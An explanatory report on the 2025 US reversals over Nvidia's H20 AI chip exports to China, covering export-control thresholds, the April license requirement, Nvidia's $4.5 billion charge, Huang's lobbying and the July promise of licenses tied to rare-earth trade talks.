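# The 2025 reversals on Nvidia H20 exports to China: the April license requirement and the July promise of licenses

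## The H20 chip and US export licensing before April 2025

In April 2025 the US government told the American chip designer Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to customers in China. Nvidia forecast a charge of $5.5 billion (Fortune, 2025), and in May it booked $4.5 billion for surplus stock and parts it had promised to buy (Nvidia, 2025). In July the government said it would approve licenses after all, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

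### Who grants a license, and how

An export license is the government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer abroad. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for, according to a Commerce Department guide that the marine insurer Steamship Mutual reproduces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, rules only on written applications and keeps them confidential, so outsiders seldom learn who applied or what answer they got. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also lets it change the rules without first publishing a proposal and inviting comment.

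In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for license applications to export advanced AI chips to China and the rest of "Country Group D:5", its list of countries under a US arms embargo. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to change their minds, whereas case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. The review policy also affects how many companies apply. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

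The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally announces a new license requirement in a published rule, but it can also impose one by writing to a single company. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. One legal basis for it is section 744.23 of the export regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give or direct the notice, which can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days. Even if the item's performance crosses no threshold, BIS can require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the buyer will put the item to a forbidden use, such as a supercomputer in China, or pass it to someone who will.

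BIS had already sent "is-informed" letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its first big set of chip controls that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Fischer, the lawyer in the headline, complained that the restrictions in such letters appear on no public control list and that a company may receive one while its competitor does not.

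A company that receives a letter under section 744.23 can still apply for a license, but under the section's wording, an application to ship a chip like the H20 to China faces a presumption of denial. One exception allows case-by-case review if an unrestricted foreign product does the same job, so whether Huawei's chips match the H20 has some legal relevance.

### Thirty-two points under the line

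The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt at a chip for China. The October 2022 controls limited both a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the House science committee that Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship H100 degraded to fit those limits (*Written Testimony*). A year later, BIS blocked the H800 by dropping link speed as a criterion (National Law Review) and replacing it with a measure of density.

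The new thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) use two measures. Total processing performance is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. It covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine to avoid the controls.

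Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Both give the same total:

296 × 8 = 2,368

148 × 16 = 2,368

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives a density of 2.9 for the H20. BIS controlled a data-center chip if it met the criteria in any row of this table.

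| Total processing performance | Performance density | The H20 (2,368 and 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | total too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | density too low |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | total too low, by 32 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | density too low |

The H20 came closest to meeting the thresholds in the third row. With 1.4% more computing power it would have reached 2,400, and its density was already well above 1.6.

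The H20's total processing performance of 2,368 and performance density of 2.9 imply a die area of about 816 square millimeters. The H100's figures imply the same area. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros. BIS does not count the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a total of 15,832, and dividing that by the density of 19.4 that TweakTown reports gives 816. The two chips therefore share a die, and Nvidia made the H20 by leaving much of it switched off. A benchmark entry that Wccftech found shows 78 working processor blocks out of a possible 144. BIS divides by the whole die area, so the idle silicon lowered the H20's density. On a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, the same performance would have raised the density to at least 3.2 and brought the chip under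 export controls.

BIS announced the rule on October 17, 2023. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia already had samples of its new chips by November 9 and described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". Whether that counts as evasion depends on the purpose of the limit. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists three aims behind the controls, one of which was to protect American companies' revenue by letting them continue to sell less advanced chips to China. Such a policy encourages companies to design chips just under the limit. But the H20 was less advanced in only some respects.

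### Computing power and memory

Beside the H100, the H20 is a weak calculator with a slightly better memory.

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. In training, when developers build a model by adjusting it over huge amounts of text, the chip processes long passages in parallel, and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Bandwidth matters more in inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, along with a growing store of data on the conversation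 so far (the "key-value cache"), so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the House committee on China, estimated in *Ban the H20* that chips use only about 10% of their computing power while generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

A rough calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters, answering one user, shows the effect. At one byte per parameter, the chip must read 70 gigabytes to generate each token. This takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.9, which limits them to about 57 and 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 half a millisecond. The H100 does it almost seven times as fast, but that saves only about 0.4 milliseconds per token.

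That 19% edge is close to a figure used throughout the debate. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later repeated the figure. It dates from a time when Nvidia had only samples, and it does not hold for every kind of inference. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each user. In the example above, the H20 runs out of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. Somala therefore claims the edge only for small batches of users. Long conversations favor the H20, because each user has a separate cache to store and read, and the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for caches after loading the model, compared with 10 on the H100. But the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found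 a way to shrink the cache by more than 90% with software, which gives chips with more computing power the advantage again in short and medium conversations.

The H20 was therefore good at inference, and for some inference work it was better than a chip the US had banned from China. Neither of BIS's two thresholds took memory into account. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS had redrawn them to catch chips useful for training advanced AI. That was a sensible target in 2023, because developers then improved their models mostly by training them on more data with more chips. From late 2024 they also improved them through inference. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better the more computation they spend on it. Developers also use inference to produce text for training the next model. Memory bandwidth,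 which the thresholds ignored, now mattered for improving models.

### Orders and alarms in early 2025

Chinese companies did not want the H20 much at first. heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* reports that they spurned Nvidia's export chips until DeepSeek's success at the start of 2025. DeepSeek let anyone download its models, so the large Chinese internet companies could build them into their products and rent them out through their cloud services. They needed inference chips to do this. In February, Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had sharply increased their H20 orders.

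Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s from January to March, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*, which relays a report in The Information. That report relies on two unnamed people, and Nvidia declined to comment on it. DeepSeek was one motive for the orders. Another, according to MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips in First 3 Months* (2025), was to buy before a possible US ban. At about $12,000 a chip, the orders would amount to about 1.3 million H20s. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia produced slightly more than a million in 2024.

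Somala's essay, published in March in the newsletter ChinaTalk, was among the early calls to stop the sales. He argued that export controls take one or two years to have an effect because buyers keep using the chips they have, and that the delay is longer for inference, where old chips stay useful. Waiting to ban the H20 would therefore do more harm than waiting had done with the H800. But the usefulness of old chips also weakens his case, as he partly concedes. China already had large stocks of older Nvidia chips and was making some of its own, so a ban could only slow the growth of its inference capacity.

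IFP's *The H20 Problem* followed in April with a more legal argument. It pointed out that BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that give the H20 its speed, when companies sold it separately but not when it was mounted on an H20. IFP wanted BIS to control any data-center chip carrying such memory or to add memory bandwidth to its thresholds.

Either change would require a new rule. For the orders already placed, IFP proposed an "is informed" letter, arguing that the buyers would build supercomputers. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system able to perform 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP credited each H20 with 74 trillion operations per second, so about 2,700 chips would meet the threshold, and calculated that they would fit into some 15,300 cubic feet. To stay legal, the buyers would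 have had to spread their chips over nearly 500 sites. The 74 trillion figure is high because it refers to TF32, a shortened number format. At full 32-bit precision the H20 manages 44 trillion, which raises the number of chips needed to about 4,500. IFP's argument still holds at that figure, because 4,500 chips would fit into roughly 26,000 cubic feet and the 1.3 million chips on order would make some 290 supercomputers.

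IFP's evidence that a buyer had already broken the rule is weaker. Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with its Hunyuan-Large model, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. IFP argued that the full training would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to be legal, while DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two. This makes it plausible that Tencent had a larger cluster but doesn't show that it did.

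IFP also expected a ban to cost Nvidia little, because customers elsewhere wanted everything it could make. This was true of future factory capacity but less true of finished H20s and parts on order, as Nvidia's charge in May would show. Shortly after IFP published, Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that the government had already notified it of the license requirement on April 9.

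## April and May 2025: the license requirement and Nvidia's charge

In the ten weeks before the notice of April 9, the administration seemed to move toward restricting the H20 and then away from it.

### From the White House to Mar-a-Lago

On January 31, President Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the first time. According to Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*, the two sides had planned the meeting for weeks. That week, DeepSeek's success had cut Nvidia's share price by 16%. When reporters asked Trump about further limits on chip exports to China, he talked about tariffs. But some of his officials already wanted to curb sales of the less advanced chips that Nvidia could still sell there. Two days before the meeting, Howard Lutnick, his nominee for Commerce secretary, had suggested at his confirmation hearing that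 DeepSeek had evaded export controls, and had promised a "very strong" response.

In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. By early April, people in the chip industry expected them any day. On April 9, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), published by National Public Radio, cited two unnamed sources who said that officials had worked on the controls for months and had them ready, but that the White House had put them on hold. The change followed a $1 million-a-head dinner that Huang attended on April 4 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. One source also said Nvidia had promised new investments in American AI data centers.

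This is weak evidence that Huang talked the president out of the controls. Feng and Allyn could not establish whether the two men spoke at the dinner. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. A third source attributed the delays to a staff shortage at BIS after federal cuts and the departure of senior officials in February.

On the day the story appeared, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. The sources may have described a real pause that was already ending, or they may have been wrong. If there was a pause, it lasted at most five days after the dinner. The staff shortage may also help explain why BIS wrote to companies instead of publishing a rule, since a notice to one company takes much less work.

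On April 14, the government told Nvidia that the license requirement would stay in effect "for the indefinite future". That same day, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the US over four years.

Nvidia disclosed both messages on April 15. Its shares fell in after-hours trading by about 6%, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters), or by almost 7%, according to *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025). Late that evening, the Commerce Department confirmed the new requirements and cited "the President's directive to safeguard our national and economic security". The trade news site DCD, citing another Reuters report, wrote that Nvidia had not warned some of its biggest customers.

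### What the notice covered

Nvidia described the requirement in one paragraph of its *Form 8-K* (2025), a type of filing companies use for news between quarterly reports.

The requirement applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in Country Group D:5. It also applied to exports to any company headquartered in those places or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by having H20s delivered to a subsidiary's data center in Malaysia, for example.

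Some press reports listed the wrong countries for D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes the group from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, according to a note in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* correctly names Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Russia and Syria alongside China. The confusion may come from Nvidia's regular reports, which describe the 2023 controls as covering groups D1, D4 and D5 and give Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples. None of those three appears on the copy of the embargo list in Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes*, so the new requirement did not cover those countries' own companies. BIS borrows only the list of countries, and the H20 stayed under the Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology, although heise online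 concluded that Washington was apparently putting the chip on a par with weapons.

The notice covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of a chip's links to other chips. The published thresholds did not include either kind of bandwidth, but a chip could now need a license because of them, even if its computing power was below every threshold.

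This made it much harder for Nvidia to design another chip for China, because a successor would have to give up the bandwidth that made the H20 attractive. If memory bandwidth alone was enough to trigger the requirement, the new chip would have to stay below 4.0 terabytes a second. Nvidia's description contains no formula, so it is unclear how to apply "combination thereof". On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on May 28, Huang said the company could not reduce Hopper, the H20's chip generation, any further.

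The government said the license requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". The close match between this wording and section 744.23 suggests that Nvidia had received an "is informed" notice under that section. If so, its license applications would normally face a presumption of denial. The concern also fits the choice of criteria, since a supercomputer depends on fast links between its chips.

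The US had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, but Nellis and Freifeld quoted IFP's argument that Tencent had "very likely" broken the existing rules, and that DeepSeek probably had too, with the supercomputer behind its V3 model. The case against Tencent was circumstantial, and IFP published it six days after the first notice, so the paper cannot have prompted the decision. But the alleged violations illustrate what a broader requirement could add. Under the existing rule, a seller without a specific notice from BIS needed a license only if it knew, or had good reason to know, that the chips were going into a supercomputer. Now Nvidia needed a license for every H20 it sold to a Chinese company.

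### The same requirement for AMD

Nvidia's rival AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the same destinations as Nvidia's filing but gives neither a bandwidth test nor a reason for the requirement. AMD said it expected to apply for licenses, with no assurance of getting them, while Nvidia's filing had not mentioned applying. The trade-policy database Global Trade Alert also records a requirement for some of Intel's AI chips, announced on April 16. The Commerce Department referred to the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents", so it was restricting a class of chips, although the details came from the companies and not from a published rule.

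AMD forecast charges of up to about $800 million, and its shares closed more than 7% lower on April 16, as NBC Miami reported. It booked roughly that amount in its second quarter, according to AMD (2025). AMD's charge, like Nvidia's, came to slightly over 10% of the quarter's sales. Nvidia still had an operating profit of $21.6 billion, while AMD made an operating loss of $134 million.

### Chips without buyers

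Nvidia's forecast of "up to approximately $5.5 billion" covered "inventory, purchase commitments, and related reserves".

Inventory includes raw materials and half-finished products as well as finished chips. A company normally lists inventory in its accounts at cost and records that cost as an expense when it sells the goods. If it no longer expects to recover the cost, it has to record the loss at once.

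Purchase commitments are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. Chip companies make them months before delivery. At the end of April, Nvidia had $29.8 billion of inventory purchase and supply obligations for all its products, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025). It can cancel or change some agreements with manufacturers before it places firm orders, but it may have to pay to do so.

Reserves are accounting entries, not cash set aside, for losses that a company expects but cannot yet measure exactly, such as the cost of canceling an order.

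Nvidia eventually booked a charge of $4.5 billion. Of this, $1.9 billion was for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion was for purchase commitments, which covered things it had ordered but did not yet own.

Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors on the May call that the H20 had no market outside China and that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock. Customers in most other countries had little reason to want an H20 because they could buy chips with several times its computing power, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which by then brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue from data-center processors. Kress slightly overstated the lack of a market, because Nvidia sold some of the stock outside China in the following quarter, with a benefit of $180 million (Fortune, 2025), or about 4% of the charge.

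The final charge was $1 billion below the April figure. Nvidia said this was because it was "able to re-use certain materials", but did not say which. The H20 and the H100 share a die, so some unfinished parts could plausibly have gone into other Hopper products. The April figure had also been a maximum, although many headlines left out the words "up to".

### The effect on Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the products sold, and Nvidia counted the H20 charge as part of that cost. Nvidia (2025) reported a non-GAAP gross margin of 61.0% for the quarter. "Non-GAAP" means that the company adjusts the standard accounting figures, in this case mainly by leaving out employees' stock awards and costs from acquisitions. In millions of dollars, the calculation is:

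26,858 gross profit ÷ 44,062 revenue = 61.0%

Adding back the charge of $4,538 million gives:

(26,858 + 4,538) ÷ 44,062 = 31,396 ÷ 44,062 = 71.3%

The charge lowered Nvidia's margin by 10.3 percentage points. Without it, Kress said, the margin would have been slightly above the company's forecast from the start of the quarter. The 71.3% figure excludes the charge but does not add revenue from the H20s that Nvidia could no longer ship, so it is not quite the margin Nvidia would have had without the license requirement.

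Nvidia's shares rose by roughly 5% in after-hours trading after the company reported that revenue had grown by 69% in a year, according to Sternlicht (2025) in *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*.

### The charge and the lost sales

Nvidia's first quarter ran from January 27 to April 27, so the notice of April 9 fell 18 days before its end. The company gave these figures for H20 sales:

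| Period | H20 sales | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 to April 8 | $4.6 billion | Completed before the requirement |
| April 9 to April 27 | $2.5 billion | Nvidia could not ship the chips |
| April 28 to July 27 | about $8.0 billion | Nvidia expected to lose them |

Nvidia forecast second-quarter revenue of $45 billion, plus or minus 2%. With H20 sales, it would have expected about $53 billion, of which the chip would have brought in about $8 billion, or 15%. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, said on the call that the $8 billion was about $3 billion more than most people had assumed.

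Sternlicht reported $10.5 billion of lost revenue, the sum of the $2.5 billion and the $8 billion, and correctly kept it separate from the $4.5 billion charge. Others confused the two. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) presented the charge as lost sales in its headline, and *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the cost at $5.5 billion "in revenue". TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Takes $5.5B Charge Over U.S. H20 Sales Restrictions* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg estimate that a $5.5 billion charge pointed to $14 billion to $18 billion of lost sales a year.

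Suppose that a finished H20 cost Nvidia $4,000 to make, a figure invented for this example, and would have sold for $12,000. If the chip becomes worthless, Nvidia takes a $4,000 charge and loses a $12,000 sale. It is $12,000 worse off than if it had sold the chip, because it has spent the $4,000 either way. Adding the charge to the lost sale to get $16,000 would count the production cost twice. If Nvidia has not started making a chip or bought any parts for it, there is no charge, and Nvidia loses only the $8,000 profit.

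The same confusion surrounds a widely quoted figure of $15 billion. On the May call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, mentioned it as an earlier estimate of the impact in China and asked whether some of it was still to come after the second quarter. He was asking about lost sales. Nvidia had accounted for $10.5 billion of them, which would leave about $4.5 billion for later quarters. Kress confirmed that there were further orders Nvidia could not fill, but she put no value on them. The charge was also about $4.5 billion, so it is easy to reach $15 billion by mistakenly adding the charge, which is a cost, to the $10.5 billion in lost sales.

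The three rows of the table also add up to about $15 billion, but $4.6 billion of that was for chips Nvidia had already sold. The total is still a useful measure of demand. It is close to the $16 billion of Chinese orders that The Information had reported for January to March, which makes that report more believable.

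## April to July 2025: Huang's lobbying, the trade talks and the promise of licenses

Once the license requirement was public, Nvidia could apply for licenses that BIS would normally deny, or it could try to get the policy changed. Huang spent the spring and early summer lobbying to change it. Meanwhile, the US and China negotiated a truce in their trade war, and by mid-July American officials were describing H20 exports as part of that truce.

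### Huang's case against the controls

Huang began lobbying in Washington on April 30, at a meeting of technology executives and legislators. He told reporters that China was "right behind us" and singled out Huawei. King and Hordern (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* that he asked that day for looser rules on exports to countries other than China. These would replace the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to limit AI exports by sorting countries into three bands.

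On May 21, Huang called export control "a failure" in a question session at the Computex trade show in Taipei, which Tom's Hardware transcribed in *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, while Chinese AI research had carried on. He also said the controls had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. He guessed that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion the next year. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in its last full financial year, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, or about a third of that amount.

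The White House turned Huang down within hours. Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI, agreed with him about selling more chips to the rest of the world. But Krishnan cited "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to the chips once they were inside China, according to *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*, a Bloomberg report in TTNews.

On the May 28 earnings call, Huang said that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was now "clearly wrong". Sternlicht noted that Huang blamed "the U.S." for the policy and named Trump only to praise him, including for dropping the diffusion rule.

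Huang argued that Chinese developers would get AI chips with or without Nvidia, because Huawei and others could make them. If the US kept Nvidia out, those companies would have the Chinese market to themselves, and their sales would pay for better chips. Developers write software for the chips they have, and by Huang's count half of the world's AI researchers work in China. Once they built on Huawei's chips, their models would run best on those chips, which would give buyers in other countries a reason to choose Huawei too. The ban would therefore help end the American lead it was meant to protect.

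Few people disputed that China could make AI chips, but they disagreed about how many. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives two estimates of Huawei's output for 2025: 200,000 chips according to sources inside the US government, and 700,000 or more according to others. The higher figure includes chips that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. On these numbers, Huawei could not have replaced the H20 in 2025. Even 700,000 is only about half of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had apparently ordered in a single quarter, although this comparison ignores differences in the chips' performance.

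Whether the controls had failed depends on what they were for. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a House subcommittee on May 7 that they had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). Huang's evidence was mostly about market share, which matters to the extent that the controls were also meant to protect American revenue, but doesn't show how much computing power China would have had without them. Rhodium Group considers it too early to call them a failure, partly because the US was slow to close loopholes.

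The claim that sales would keep China dependent on American technology is the weakest part of the argument. Rhodium Group agrees with Huang that the 2022 controls greatly sped up China's drive for self-reliance, and thinks a strategy of dependence might have worked before then. But Chinese companies now expect the US to cut them off again, so they have reason to invest in Huawei even while they buy H20s. Huawei was reportedly working on software that would let its chips run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The Chinese government could also steer buyers away from Nvidia, and its 2024 energy-efficiency rules already technically barred new H20 installations. Relaxing US limits whenever Chinese chips improve would also give Beijing another reason to improve them.

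Huang said that Chinese researchers without enough Nvidia chips would "use the second best". So selling them the H20 would help Chinese AI right away, in return for a dependence that might not last. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that a million H20s could "significantly narrow, if not overtake," the American lead in AI.

### Magnets, tariffs and chip-design software

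After Trump announced new tariffs on April 2, China retaliated with tariffs and began to require export permits for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. On April 9, the day of the first notice to Nvidia, the US escalated the trade war further by raising its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, on top of an earlier 20% tariff over fentanyl.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, put China's share of rare earths and magnets at "something like 90%". The permits threatened production of cars, robots and wind turbines in the US and elsewhere.

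The two governments met in Geneva in May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), dated May 12, each side removed its later tariff increases, suspended another 24 percentage points of tariffs for 90 days and kept 10 points in place. China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the US since April 2. The statement does not mention chips or American export controls. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) adds, "Other U.S. measures will remain in place."

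The Geneva text did not mention rare earths by name either. China's permit rules cover exports to every country, as Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025) point out in *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of ‘de-escalation’*, so China could argue that the rules were not a measure against the US. American officials soon accused China of choking off supplies. China, in turn, objected to BIS's May guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls. Rhodium Group believes that this guidance prompted China to hold back rare-earth licenses.

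In late May, BIS began restricting other exports to China, largely through "is informed" letters. The restrictions covered chip-design software, jet-engine technology and ethane, a component of natural gas used to make plastics. BIS told the software company Cadence that its shipments posed "an unacceptable risk" of military use. But *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a June Bloomberg report on TTNews, described the curbs as a way to make China approve rare-earth exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said so openly on June 11: when China "pulled out their card of these rare earth magnets, we put in ours".

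The US had usually kept national-security controls out of trade talks. One exception was in 2018, when Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecom company ZTE after China's president, Xi Jinping, asked him to.

Negotiators reached a framework in London on June 10. The US signed it in the last week of June, according to Lutnick, who said that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures". Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) reported in *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent* that these included curbs on ethane, chip software and jet engines. In early July, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens began restoring Chinese customers' access to their design software, and GE Aerospace could ship jet engines again, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). China kept its permit system and only sped up approvals, so it could slow them again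 at any time.

### The promise of July 14

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Neither Nvidia nor the White House disclosed what they discussed, according to The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025). The New York Times later reported, citing two people familiar with the meeting, that Huang had argued for making American technology the world's standard. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, was also there and supported him. Trump made his decision by the end of the hourlong meeting, according to the same report. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited the report in a letter to Lutnick.

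Four days later, with Huang in Beijing, Nvidia announced in a blog post that it was applying to sell the H20 again. "The U.S. government has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted," the company wrote, adding that it hoped to start deliveries soon.

Nvidia was reporting a promise of licenses. BIS had not yet issued any, and the license requirement remained in force. Huang blurred the difference between a promise and an approval in Beijing when he told reporters that the government "has approved for us filing licenses to start shipping H20s", and Kurtenbach (2025) wrote in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* that Nvidia had "won approval". AMD was more careful, saying that the Commerce Department would review its applications for the MI308 and that AMD would resume shipments once it had approval.

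After the promise of licenses, Chinese companies scrambled to buy H20s, two sources told Reuters. One of them said Nvidia had drawn up a list where Chinese companies could register for possible purchases. The sources said ByteDance was among the applicants, but ByteDance denied it.

### What Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks said

On July 15, three officials explained the decision, and each of them gave more than one reason.

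Lutnick tied the promise of licenses to rare earths. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, without giving details. On CNBC he said that as part of this deal "we told them that we would start to resell them". In the same interview, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025), he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and said the US should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. This is a blunter version of Huang's argument, and it would justify the sales even if China had offered nothing in return.

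Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked whether the deal was a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). But he also said the US would approve the licenses if it judged that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that they did. In that case, refusing licenses would only reduce Nvidia's sales and help Huawei expand abroad.

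Bessent's condition resembles the exception in section 744.23 for chips with a foreign equivalent. But he spoke of "a judgment" and gave no figures. An equivalent chip would make the H20 redundant only if enough were available, and the rush of Chinese buyers suggests that too few were.

Sacks said that the US still refused to sell China its most advanced chips and that the H20 was "a heavily deprecated chip". He, too, called the decision "part of the overall trade negotiation". Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told CNBC, in an article reposted by Newsio (2025), that Huang's arguments matched Sacks's thinking and that this had helped to sway the administration.

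### Was the H20 part of the magnets deal?

On June 9, as the London talks opened, Hassett said that the US would ease export controls in return for rare earths, but not those on "very, very high end Nvidia stuff". Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reported that this exception included the H20 and that he was thinking of easing controls on "other semiconductors". Bloomberg reported that the US would roll back only measures from the previous month. It said that controls on advanced Nvidia chips were not up for negotiation in London, although Huang had urged the administration to ease them.

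On June 11, the day after the framework, Bessent also told a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). When a senator asked about plans to give China more access to advanced chips, he cited the H20 control as proof of the opposite and called the H20 "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip". Five weeks later he suggested that China already had an equivalent chip. By August he saw no national security issue in selling the same H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025).

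The H20 also stands apart from the restrictions that the US did lift under the framework:

| US restriction | Start | Outcome | Part of the exchange, according to officials in June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | After Geneva | Lifted by early July | Yes |
| Ethane | After Geneva | Lifted by early July | Yes |
| Jet engines | After Geneva | Lifted by early July | Yes |
| H20 | April 9 | Licenses promised by July 14 | No |

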